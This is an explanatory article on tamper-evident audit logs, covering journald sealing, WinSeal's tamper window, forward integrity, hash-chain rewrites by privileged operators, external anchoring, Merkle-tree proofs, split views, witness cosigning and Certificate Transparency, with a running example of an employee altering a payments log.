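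The researchers reported their findings in January 2023 and published them in June, after the developers had stopped replying. The two fixes came out in December with systemd 255. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still lists the filtering problem as disputed. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings were security vulnerabilities.

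Few people may have relied on the feature, which may help explain why the weaknesses lasted eleven years. In June 2022, Jędrzejewski-Szmek's *are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?* asked Fedora users whether anybody needed it. The message described the code as old, "not widely used" and without real tests, and raised the option of dropping it from Fedora. It also warned that sealing probably would not prevent unnoticed deletion.

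### The tamper window

Even a correct version of journald's sealing leaves entries from the current epoch exposed. If an epoch lasts 15 minutes and an intruder arrives in the fourteenth minute, nearly 14 minutes of entries are still unsealed. The *tamper window* is the time between an event and the moment its record is protected.

Logs that go straight to a remote server have a tamper window too, because records first wait in the machine's memory, where an intruder could alter them. Mishra and Sekar measured this window for several Linux logging systems in *Sealing the Window*. On busy machines, it lasted 1 to 10 seconds for auditd and Sysdig, which are both widely available. The researchers' earlier system, eAudit, typically had a window of about 75 milliseconds on a busy machine but 7 seconds on an idle one.

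This odd result came from how eAudit collected records. Each processor core stored them in its own cache, which only that core could empty. On a quiet machine, some cores were idle for long periods, and their records stayed in the cache. In the new system, WinSeal, active cores also empty the caches of idle ones, and a background process does this when the whole machine is nearly idle. The records then go over an encrypted connection to a remote server, where the logging machine can add records but not change or remove them.

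This reduced the tamper window to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10. Mishra and Sekar looked at 15 recent attacks that turn an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's, and the fastest needed 8 milliseconds to gain control and stop the logging program. In most cases, then, WinSeal would have sent the first traces of the attack before the attacker could reach them. But the longest windows can last as long as the fastest attack, and the researchers accept that quicker attacks may exist. A network failure can also stretch the window to minutes.

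WinSeal can tag each record as the machine creates it. Every record gets a sequence number and its own key, which WinSeal erases after use. Earlier systems made tags one at a time, but WinSeal's cores need to take turns only for the sequence number and can calculate the tags in parallel. If a record is lost, a checker can still verify later ones because the sequence number shows which key belongs to each record.

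The calculation has to be very simple, because Linux restricts what add-on programs may do in the core of the operating system. WinSeal splits a record into blocks m_0 to m_r and treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial:

M(x) = m_0 + m_1x + m_2x² + … + m_rx^r (mod p)

Here p is a prime number. The key has two 64-bit halves, K′ and K″, and the tag is

M(K′) ⊕ K″

The first half of the key, K′, determines where to evaluate the polynomial, and the second half masks the result. Two different records give the same result for at most r of the 2^64 possible values of K′, so a changed record is extremely unlikely to match the original tag. This type of MAC is weak if a program reuses a key, but forward integrity already requires a new key for each tag.

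Erasing those keys takes care. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may remove an instruction to overwrite data that the program never reads again. The operating system may also copy a key from memory to disk. WinSeal guards against both, but Mishra and Sekar acknowledge that traces of a key could occasionally survive elsewhere in memory.

WinSeal slowed demanding test programs by 9.5% on average without the tags, slightly more than eAudit's 8.4%, and by 15% with them. Two earlier systems that tag every record, KennyLoggings and Quicklog2, slowed similar programs by 2,000% to 3,000%. Their designers had reported slowdowns of around 10% on lighter workloads, and Mishra and Sekar got similar results on those workloads. WinSeal's advantage therefore matters most on very busy machines.

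Mishra and Sekar describe sending records away quickly as tamper prevention, and tagging them as tamper detection. They conclude that the two reinforce each other. If an attacker takes over at time t and the tamper window is t_w, the outcomes are as follows:

| Time of the event | Fast remote copy only | Tags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before t − t_w | The record survives | The attacker can delete it, but a check shows this | The record survives |
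| Between t − t_w and t | The attacker can delete it without trace | The attacker can delete it, but a check shows this | The attacker can delete it, but a check shows this |
| After t | No protection | No protection | No protection |

An attacker who only wants to hide how a break-in worked may not care whether the tampering is detected. If tags are the only protection, the attacker can wipe the local log, and investigators must then treat everything on the machine as suspect. A fast remote copy preserves most of the evidence, and the tags reveal tampering with entries that haven't been copied yet, either because they were written in the last few milliseconds or because the network is down.

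The remote copy also makes the tags safer. WinSeal starts from a new random secret about every 65,000 records and sends the next secret to the remote server inside the log. Someone who obtained an old secret could forge only one batch. During a network failure, WinSeal keeps using the current sequence of keys until the server confirms that it has the new secret.

Mishra and Sekar recommend fast remote copying for every machine with a reliable connection, and tags as well for the most valuable of these machines. They consider tags essential for laptops and other machines that often go offline.

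### The need for an honest start

All of these designs need an initial period in which the logging machine is uncompromised. Ma and Tsudik assume that nobody has compromised it when it generates its first keys. Yavuz and colleagues assume that it follows the scheme until an attacker takes over. Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker has full administrative power when logging begins or for a few seconds afterwards. Since logging usually starts just after the machine does, this essentially means the attacker hadn't compromised the machine before it started up.

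That assumption is reasonable for an outside attacker. It can also hold for an employee who becomes an administrator in March and wants to change an entry from February. It doesn't hold for Lind if he installed the payments server, because he could have kept a copy of A_0 and used it to calculate every key the server has since erased. The tags he made for a false history would then pass the trusted machine's checks. A copy of the first private key would let him do the same to a log with aggregate signatures.

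The problem remains even if an outside auditor holds A_0, because the logging machine also needs A_0, at least briefly, and whoever controls the machine at that moment can copy it. The auditor can confirm that the tags match the key but cannot tell whether anyone else has it. In LogFAS, the key generation centre must also be honest, since it creates the private keys for every entry in advance.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest using their scheme on a computer whose "marginally-trusted" operator might want to alter past log entries. This works only if something keeps the early keys from the operator. Another of their examples is an electronic wallet, a device that a customer carries but whose secrets belong to a bank. Its tamper-resistant casing is supposed to keep the customer out, and the log is there in case the casing fails. An ordinary server has no such barrier against its administrator.

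A short tamper window doesn't help against such an administrator either. WinSeal's window of a few milliseconds matters when the log has to secure entries before an intruder gains control. Lind had control before he redirected the refund, so he could have interfered with the logging first.

Forward integrity also does not protect the payments company's customers from tampering with any entry by the company itself, because the company set up the server, generated A_0 and runs the trusted machine.

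## Why an operator can rewrite a chained log, and how outside checkpoints expose it

A company that controls its log, its keys and every copy can replace the whole log with a false one that passes every check. An outsider can expose this only by comparing the false log with something the company could not replace.

### Rewriting the whole chain

When someone replaced Lind's name in entry 2 with Osei's, the check failed because entry 3 still held the old hash of entry 2. But a person who can change entry 2 can usually change entry 3 too. They can store the new hash in entry 3. That changes entry 3's hash, so they update entry 4 to match, and continue to the end of the log.

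| Entry | Content after the rewrite | Original hash | Hash after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Osei created refund 7731 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Osei changed the card | a94b | 61b7 |
| 3 | Baran approved the refund | 30d2 | 8e05 |
| 4 | Payment program sent the refund | e5f8 | c472 |

Every entry now holds the correct hash of the one before it, so the check passes and Osei appears responsible. The only trace is the final hash, which changed from e5f8 to c472. A checker who never saw e5f8 has no reason to suspect tampering.

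A long log is no safer than a short one, because an ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes a second. *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs* (Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg, 2004) describes the same problem in databases. An insider with full access could rerun all the past transactions with any changes they liked, then replace the original with the result. *QCIVET* (2026), which proposes audit records for quantum computing, calls this a "globally consistent rewrite".

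### Where a key stops helping

Whether a MAC or signature on the chain exposes a rewrite depends on which of the four levels of control the insider has.

| What the insider controls | Chain without a key | Chain with one fixed key | Chain with keys that change and are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The stored log | Rewrite passes | Rewrite fails | Rewrite fails |
| 2. Also the current key | Rewrite passes | Rewrite passes | Rewrite fails for entries older than the insider's access to the key |
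| 3. Also the logging program | Rewrite passes | Rewrite passes | Rewrite fails for entries older than the takeover |
| 4. Also the checker and the copies it uses | Rewrite passes | Rewrite passes | Rewrite passes |

A fixed key helps only at level 1. A key that changes over time also protects older entries at levels 2 and 3, provided the insider never had the starting key. No key helps at level 4, because the payments company generated the starting key itself or, if the log uses digital signatures, holds the private key.

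### "Immutable" logs and an accurate claim

A hash chain doesn't stop anyone from overwriting a disk, so developers are wrong at all four levels when they call a hash-chained log "immutable", as they often do. At level 4 the word is also misleading about detection, since a change may go unnoticed.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe an open-source program of the same name that screens plans for editing the human genome, including plans written by AI agents, and records its decisions in a hash-chained log. They write that the chain "detects accidental corruption and unprivileged tampering but not a privileged rewrite". They explain that in the current release the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and could therefore rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the chain.

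BioFirewall's developers say that adding a key would reveal tampering by someone who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key. To detect tampering by the administrator, the laboratory would have to publish the latest hash externally, for example in an append-only store held by a second party. BioFirewall has a place to connect such a store, but its developers don't run one.

This claim is useful because it specifies which changes the chain will reveal and who could still make changes that it won't. A regulator who reads it knows that a laboratory running BioFirewall on its own server could rewrite its own screening history, whereas the word "immutable" would suggest that it couldn't. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes a program that authorises AI agents' actions, states just as directly that a privileged rewrite of the program's whole audit database is detectable only if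 someone has anchored the latest hash externally.

### Time-stamping and the origin of anchoring

A *checkpoint* is a signed statement of a log's length and latest hash, such as "4 entries, latest hash e5f8". *Anchoring* means placing a checkpoint where the privileged operator cannot change it. If the payments company had sent that checkpoint to its bank, the company could not later pass off the log ending in c472 as the original.

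The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted people such as inventors to be able to prove when they had written something. An inventor could send each document to a service that recorded the date and kept a copy, but the service could then read the document or lose it. Haber and Stornetta proposed sending only the document's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, and doesn't have to store anything.

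That left the possibility of a dishonest service, which could sign any date it liked. Their first remedy was to link the certificates. The certificate for the nth request is

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n)

where t_n is the time, id_n identifies the customer, y_n is the hash the customer sent, and L_n is information from the previous certificate:

L_n = (t_{n−1}, id_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1}))

The service also tells each customer who made the next request. The service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold to insert a document into last Tuesday's sequence. A challenger can ask those customers for their certificates and follow the links as far as they like. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only way left to cheat was to prepare a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would follow.

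Their second remedy uses no central service. The document's hash selects, effectively at random, k users who must sign and date it. If a fraction ε of users are dishonest, a forger has to try about ε^(−k) hashes before finding one that selects only dishonest users. With half of all users dishonest and k = 80, that is about 10^24 attempts.

Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company could add the hash of every document to a daily log and have only the log time-stamped each evening. A year later, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) described a company that links its own accounting records in a chain and sends the final value for each period to an outside service. The service combines its customers' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. It could publish that value in a newspaper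 advertisement, which libraries would keep on microfilm. With a million hashes in the batch, each customer would need to save only 20 other hashes to prove that theirs was included.

### An example with hourly checkpoints

Suppose the payments company sends a checkpoint to an outside auditor every hour. At 10:20 Lind redirects another refund, and the log records this as entry 9. By 11:00 the log has 14 entries.

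If Lind changes entry 9 at 10:50 and recalculates the chain, the checkpoints won't expose the change, because the auditor doesn't yet have one that covers that entry. At 11:00 the company sends the auditor the latest hash of the altered log, and every later check will confirm the altered version.

If Lind waits until 11:05, the auditor will already have the hash of the original 14 entries. Lind can still recalculate the chain, but the new hash for entry 14 won't match the one the auditor holds.

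| When Lind changes entry 9 | Hash in the auditor's 11:00 checkpoint | Hash of entry 14 at the next check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | b3f0 | b3f0 | Match |
| 10:50 | 58d2 | 58d2 | Match |
| 11:05 | b3f0 | 58d2 | Mismatch |

To hide the later change, Lind would have to find a different set of 14 entries whose final hash is also b3f0, which is infeasible with a hash of normal length. His access to the company's keys doesn't help him.

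The mismatch also helps locate the change. If the log still matches the 10:00 checkpoint but not the 11:00 one, the first altered entry is from the hour between them.

AWS CloudTrail logs activity in customers' Amazon cloud accounts. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, once a customer turns on the feature, CloudTrail produces an hourly digest file containing a hash of each log file from the past hour and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with its own private key, so the customer's administrators can't forge one. However, the digests are stored in the same place as the logs, so an administrator with sufficient permissions could delete both. The feature also detects tampering only if someone runs the check, and customers must trust AWS not to sign a false digest.

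### How long a rewrite can go undetected

The example follows a general rule. Let T be the interval between checkpoints, e the time of an entry, and c the time of the first checkpoint after it. An operator can change the entry at time a without contradicting any checkpoint only if

e < a < c

An operator can rewrite an entry undetected only until the next checkpoint covers it, which takes at most one anchoring interval, T. If the checkpoint takes time d to reach its holder, the limit is T + d. This limit is the log's tamper window with respect to its own operator. With hourly checkpoints, no delivery delay, and entries spread evenly through the hour, an entry is exposed for 30 minutes on average.

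Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested the same rule by number of entries. CATP records which actions an AI agent's access policy allowed. Zhou saved checkpoints after entries 200 and 400 of a 600-entry log, then removed entries from the end. The later checkpoint exposed the removal when 350 entries remained, but not when 550 remained. The shortened log passed its own internal check in both cases.

Zhou adds that choosing an interval guarantees little by itself. The operator also has to publish the checkpoints, someone independent has to keep them, and a checker has to use them. If the connection to the auditor fails for six hours, the limit is at least six hours, whatever interval was set. The operator may also cause the delay. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that someone has to monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. The auditor in the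 example should therefore treat a late checkpoint as a warning.

### Choosing the interval

How short the interval between checkpoints needs to be depends partly on how soon someone knows which entries are worth changing. Haber and Stornetta observed that a company may produce many documents a day and learn only much later that a few are incriminating. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Time-stamping them daily works well because they have already been time-stamped by the time the company knows which ones to change.

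Entry 2 of the payments log is different, because Lind knew it was incriminating as soon as he redirected the refund at 09:15:40. With hourly checkpoints he has more than 44 minutes to alter it, and with checkpoints every minute he has 20 seconds.

More frequent checkpoints take more time and money. Snodgrass and colleagues first considered having an outside service notarise the hash of every change to a database, but judged this too slow and expensive. They then reduced it to one hash per transaction, and finally to one a day, taken at midnight, that covered everything before it. With daily hashes, however, a failed check would identify only the day of the altered data.

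In their tests, the auditing features made the database 9% to 16% slower, mostly because of the hashing. Varying the notary's response time from one to four seconds made no difference, because the database kept working while it waited. More frequent anchoring therefore need not slow a system down much, and its main drawbacks are the fees and the work of keeping the checkpoints.

Those fees vary enormously. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that recording a checkpoint would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, which fluctuate, a year of anchoring would cost as follows:

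| Interval | Checkpoints a year | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | $0.84 | $2,500 |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | $20 | $60,000 |
| 1 minute | 525,600 | $1,200 | $3.6 million |

A payments company could easily justify spending $1,200 a year to reduce the window from an hour to a minute, but $3.6 million would be hard to justify.

The interval can also depend on the risk of each action. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes safeguards for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. The payments company could similarly send a checkpoint whenever an administrator changes a refund. It should also keep the regular schedule, because the auditor would notice a missing 11:00 checkpoint but can't know when to expect one triggered by Lind's actions.

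### Who should hold the checkpoints

The holder could be another department, an outside auditor, a time-stamping authority, a locked cloud storage account or a public blockchain. A *time-stamping authority* is an organisation that signs hashes together with the current time. A *public blockchain* is also a hash chain, but many independent computers maintain it, and rewriting it requires control over much of the network.

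| Holder | Who must collude with the operator to hide a rewrite | What the holder or the public can read | If the holder disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second department | Someone who can change that department's records, or a manager in charge of both | The checkpoint | The company inherits the checkpoints and could change them |
| Outside auditor | Someone who can change the auditor's records | The checkpoint, and the log itself during an audit | The checkpoints may be lost unless someone else has copies |
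| Time-stamping authority | Someone who can use its signing key or set its clock | Only a hash | Existing time-stamps can remain valid if the authority retires its key properly |
| Locked storage account | The storage provider | The checkpoint, for anyone with access to the account | The checkpoints may be lost, and the company could cause this by closing an account it owns |
| Public blockchain | Enough of the network's participants to rewrite its history | The checkpoint and its timing, for everyone | The record survives the loss of any single participant |

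A second department is the cheapest choice and may be enough against Lind if he has no influence there. It doesn't protect the company's customers, because the chief executive runs both departments. The locked storage account has a similar problem if the payments company owns it. A customer or regulator could avoid this by owning the account instead.

An outside auditor can examine the log as well as keep the checkpoints. But being a separate company doesn't make an auditor independent. Snodgrass and colleagues cite Enron and WorldCom, two US companies whose accounting frauds became public in 2001 and 2002, as cases in which supposedly independent auditors conspired with the companies they audited.

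Time-stamping authorities follow the RFC 3161 standard, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The authority receives only a hash and must not examine it beyond checking its length. It must also leave the requester's identity out of the time-stamp. If the authority closes and gives an accepted reason when revoking its certificate, its earlier time-stamps remain valid. If someone steals its key, no time-stamp made with that key is trustworthy on its own, because the thief can backdate new ones. Adams and colleagues suggest getting time-stamps from two authorities as one way to deal with this.

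A time-stamp proves less than a checkpoint in an auditor's records. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a time-stamp shows that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time. It doesn't rule out other versions, so a dishonest company could have two versions of its log stamped at 11:00 and choose between them later. An auditor who expects exactly one checkpoint an hour would notice the second.

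Public blockchains are most useful when the parties can't agree in advance on who should hold the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who already agree on an auditor. A blockchain stores only the checkpoint, so someone still has to keep the log.

Hashes and signatures can also become unsafe as computers and attacks improve. If someone learned how to find two documents with the same hash, every time-stamp based on that hash function would become doubtful. Renewing the time-stamp with a stronger method before the old one fails prevents this. Bayer and colleagues corrected the 1991 paper's renewal method by having the new time-stamp cover the document together with its old certificate, because the certificate alone contains only the old hash. Renewing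 a log's time-stamp therefore requires processing the original entries again.

### Whether anchoring only moves the trust elsewhere

A customer who relies on an outside checkpoint no longer has to trust the payments company alone, but must also trust whoever holds the checkpoint. One could object that this just replaces one trusted party with another.

Outside checkpoints still require trust in whoever holds them, but the holder, like an outside storage provider, has different interests from the payments company. A time-stamping authority doesn't know that the hash it signs relates to refunds, and it would risk its whole business by backdating a time-stamp. An auditor who depends on the company's fees offers less assurance.

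The holder also has much less to protect. The company has to secure a large, busy log on machines that many of its staff can use, while the holder only has to keep a short value for each interval. Zhou's checkpoint data took up at most 192 bytes, so a year of hourly checkpoints would need at most about 1.7 megabytes. The holder doesn't need to understand the log or have access to the company's systems.

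The holder of a checkpoint can also do little harm alone. An auditor who changed a stored checkpoint could make an intact log appear altered, but the false value would lack the company's signature. The company could hide a rewrite only with the auditor's help. It can make such collusion much harder by sending each checkpoint to several holders, such as its bank, its auditor and a time-stamping authority. A rewritten log would then not match the records of any holder who refused to take part.

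## Proving that a log has only grown and that everyone sees the same one

An auditor who holds two checkpoints of a hash-chained log can confirm that the later one extends the earlier one only by obtaining every entry written in between and recomputing the chain. That is a lot of data for a busy log, and the company may not want to hand over the entries. If the hashes are arranged in a Merkle tree, the auditor can do the check with a few hashes and without seeing the entries. The auditor still can't tell whether someone else who relies on the log, such as a bank, has received different checkpoints. To find out, they have to compare checkpoints, either directly or through an intermediary.

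### A logger that nobody trusts

Crosby and Wallach divide a logging system into clients, a logger and auditors. Clients produce events and send them to the logger, which stores them. After each event, the logger signs and returns a *commitment*, a checkpoint for the whole log so far. Auditors collect commitments and ask the logger to prove that the commitments are consistent with one another.

Crosby and Wallach don't trust the logger, trust a client only while it is adding an event, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Clients must pass their commitments to the auditors immediately. After that, a client that colludes with the logger can't help it change the event undetected.

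These assumptions differ from those behind forward integrity:

| | Forward integrity | Crosby and Wallach's model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty of the logger | Honest until someone takes it over | Possibly dishonest from the start |
| Entries it protects | Those written before the takeover | Every entry a client added correctly |
| What the protection relies on | Keys the logger erased in time | At least one honest auditor with commitments from many clients |
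| Checking an entry just after adding it | Unnecessary | Necessary |

The last row follows from the first. If the logger is honest until a takeover, the client doesn't need to check new entries before then, and it is too late to check them afterwards. If the logger may always have been dishonest, the client should ask straight away for proof that its entry is in the log.

Forward integrity could not protect entry 2 of the payments log, because Lind controlled the server before he redirected the refund. Crosby and Wallach's model could protect it if the program that reported the change belonged to someone other than the payments company and had already passed on the commitment. But if the company's own server both produces and logs the events, the client and the logger are the same party, and the model protects only what the company chose to commit.

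### Eight entries in a tree

A *Merkle tree* is a tree of hashes, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose the payments log has eight entries by 10:00. The logger hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains:

h3 = H(0 ‖ entry 3)

h3–4 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)

The leading 0 marks the hash of an entry and the leading 1 marks the hash of a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

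| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h1–8 |
| Fours | h1–4, h5–8 |
| Pairs | h1–2, h3–4, h5–6, h7–8 |
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

The hash at the top, h1–8, is the *root*. It depends on every entry, just as the last hash of a chain does. The company signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed pair is the checkpoint.

Suppose the bank has this checkpoint and wants proof that entry 3, Baran's approval, is in the log. The company sends it entry 3 and an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: h4, h1–2 and h5–8. The bank then works its way up the tree:

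1. It hashes entry 3 to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h3–4.
3. It combines h1–2 with h3–4 to get h1–4.
4. It combines h1–4 with h5–8 to get a root, and compares this with the root in the checkpoint.

If the roots match, the bank has the same entry 3 that the company committed to. To reach the same root from a different entry, the company would have to find two inputs with the same hash at some step, which is infeasible. The proof needs no signature of its own, because the bank does the calculation itself.

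An auditor checks that the log has only grown. Suppose it holds an earlier checkpoint for four entries, whose root is h1–4, and now receives the one for eight. Here the *consistency proof* is a single hash, h5–8. The auditor combines its own copy of h1–4 with h5–8 and compares the result with the new root.

This is convincing because the old root, which fixes entries 1 to 4, is one of the two values hashed together to make the new root. If Lind had changed entry 2 between the two checkpoints, h2, h1–2 and h1–4 would all have changed. The company would have to find a false h5–8 that, when hashed with the auditor's h1–4, gave the altered root, which is also infeasible.

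Checkpoints covering four and eight entries make a simple example. If the earlier checkpoint had covered three entries instead of four, the proof would need four hashes: h1–2, h3, h4 and h5–8. The auditor would rebuild the old root from h1–2 and h3, and the new root from all four hashes.

An auditor needs both inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in a log the company signed, but the company could have signed a different log an hour earlier. A consistency proof between two checkpoints shows that the later log starts with all the entries of the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Once the auditor has checked it, they can discard the old checkpoint, because the new one commits to the same early entries.

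### Speed in 2009 and now

Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million events (a record of four million events from 13 of their department's servers, replayed 20 times). The proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB. With a hash chain, the logger would have needed to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

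The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core. It spent 83% of its time on signatures, and the rate would have risen to 10,500 if another machine had done the signing. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries from anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch them from disk. The tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the 14 GB of events, nearly doubling the storage.

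Current software is several times faster. Tessera is a free library that developers can build into their programs to create this kind of log. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* gives speeds of over 10,000 entries a second on an ordinary file system and 5,000 on Google's cloud. It also reports that IPng Networks, a Swiss user, reached 18,000. According to Tessera's performance notes, reaching 10,000 required fast solid-state storage and up to seven processor cores, but a small, free Google virtual machine handled more than 1,500.

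In the test at 10,000 entries a second, new entries took about three seconds on average to enter the tree. An operator can change an entry before then without contradicting any root, so the delay counts towards the tamper window.

The method also suits much smaller logs. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that logs the actions of AI agents on a user's own computer. It handles about 400 actions a second, and an inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each).

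### Complete search results and provable deletion

Auditors often want every entry of some kind, such as all refunds over £400, rather than one known entry. The company could answer with a list that leaves out refund 7731, and inclusion proofs for the refunds on the list would not reveal the omission.

Crosby and Wallach solve this by storing a summary beside each hash in the tree and having the hashes above cover it. For refunds, the summary could be the largest amount in that branch. To answer the auditor, the logger opens every branch whose summary is over £400 and sends only the hash and summary of the others. The auditor can see from these summaries that no unopened branch contains a refund over £400.

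The same technique lets a company delete old entries and prove that it deleted only what the rules allowed. The company keeps the hash and summary of each deleted branch, and the summary shows that the rules didn't require keeping anything in the branch. In one test, the prototype removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree.

The company has to choose the summaries when it starts the log, so an auditor can't later demand proof for a search that nobody planned. Once the company deletes a branch, it can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints from that part of the log, so auditors need to finish those checks before then.

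### Split views

So far, each reader has checked the log alone. A dishonest company can satisfy every reader separately and still deceive them by keeping two logs. A *split view* is the showing of different versions of one log to different readers. Here is one for the payments log, with invented roots:

| | Shown to the bank | Shown to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Lind changed the card | Osei changed the card |
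| Root after 4 entries | 2b9f | d046 |
| Root after 8 entries | 71ce | 0fa3 |
| Inclusion proofs | Pass | Pass |
| Consistency proof from 4 to 8 | Passes | Passes |

Both versions are valid logs that have only grown, so the regulator cannot tell from its own version that the bank has another.

Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, studied the same problem for shared files. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, then built a file system that people could use without trusting the server. They were concerned partly with software projects that keep their source code on other people's machines. In 2003 an intruder had gained full control of the main servers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and its developers had to stop work for several days to look for damage.

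Li and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified system. Whenever users read or change a file, they sign that operation together with the complete history of operations before it. The server can't forge a user's signature, but it can hide one user's change from another. In this example, it hides A's change to file 2 from B:

| Operation | History that A signs | History that B signs |
|---|---|---|
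| 1 | A reads file 2 | A reads file 2 |
| 2 | B changes file 3 | B changes file 3 |
| 3 | A reads file 3 | A reads file 3 |
| 4 | A changes file 2 | B reads the old file 2 |

After that, the server can never merge the two histories, because anything A signs later will cover a history that lacks B's last operation, and B's software will detect the omission. The server therefore has to hide all of A's later operations from B, and all of B's from A. If either user sees one later operation by the other, or if they talk to each other, they will discover the fork. Li and colleagues call this guarantee *fork consistency*.

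Li and colleagues also argue that no system can do better without a trusted party online. Suppose A changes a file and disconnects, and B then connects without knowing about A. If the server discards A's change, B has no way to tell. To limit the damage, they suggest a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that the server can't have separated them for more than five seconds.

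The operator of an audit log signs the history, which makes a fork more incriminating. If the bank and the regulator find that they hold different roots for eight entries, both signed by the payments company, anyone can see that the company signed two histories. If their checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, they have to ask the company for a consistency proof linking the two checkpoints. The company can't produce one if the checkpoints come from conflicting histories, but it might blame a technical fault.

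### Comparing notes and using witnesses

Computer scientists call the exchange of checkpoints among readers *gossip*. Crosby and Wallach require only that some honest auditor check each commitment, so the total work grows with the number of entries, and adding auditors doesn't multiply it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that passing signed roots to an honest monitor is enough for the monitor to detect a logger that presents conflicting histories.

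Gossip reveals a split view only after it has happened, and readers need a way to reach each other that the operator can't block. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using connections people already have, such as the contact lists in a messaging service, which would remove the need for a separate gossip system or a trusted public noticeboard.

A *witness* is an independent party that does the comparison before readers rely on a checkpoint. It confirms a new checkpoint only if that checkpoint extends the last one it saw. When the payments company issues its checkpoint for eight entries, it sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the four-entry root in its own records and, if the proof passes, adds its signature, called a *cosignature*. If the company later sends a root from a different version of the log, the proof will fail and the witness will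 refuse to sign.

Only a service that compares each checkpoint with the last one it accepted can confirm that a log has continued without a rewrite, according to Mih (2026) in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. A time-stamping authority doesn't make this comparison, so it would stamp a rewritten log as well as the original. Mih adds that a witness that makes the comparison must treat a failure as evidence that someone has changed the log, and never as an error to retry.

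One witness could collude with the company. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can prevent split views by demanding cosignatures from a quorum, meaning a minimum number of witnesses. How many witnesses must be dishonest for a split view to succeed depends on the quorum. If there are n witnesses and readers demand k cosignatures, any two groups of k witnesses have at least

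2k − n

members in common. Those members would have to sign both versions of the log, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, the choices are:

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a quorum of two, the company could show one version of the log to two honest witnesses and another to two others. A quorum of four makes deception much harder, but if two witnesses go offline, the company can't issue a checkpoint that readers will accept. This assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses.

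### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind protects websites. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. A browser accepts certificates from any authority on its list, so a single careless or compromised authority can endanger every site. In 2011 someone hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

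That attack led to Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates. The authority submits each certificate to logs run by independent organisations, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs. Certificates without the required timestamps "simply fail to validate" under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy. Existing logs receive about 300 certificates a second, according to transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*.

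The logs have exposed real failures, including one described in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

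The first of these certificates was more than 18 months old when somebody posted about the problem on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, but the service missed the ones for Cloudflare's own address. It didn't send alerts for certificates that name an IP address, its filters were inadequate for the number of certificates it handles, and Cloudflare hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they produced too much noise. Staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders before a message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right team. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

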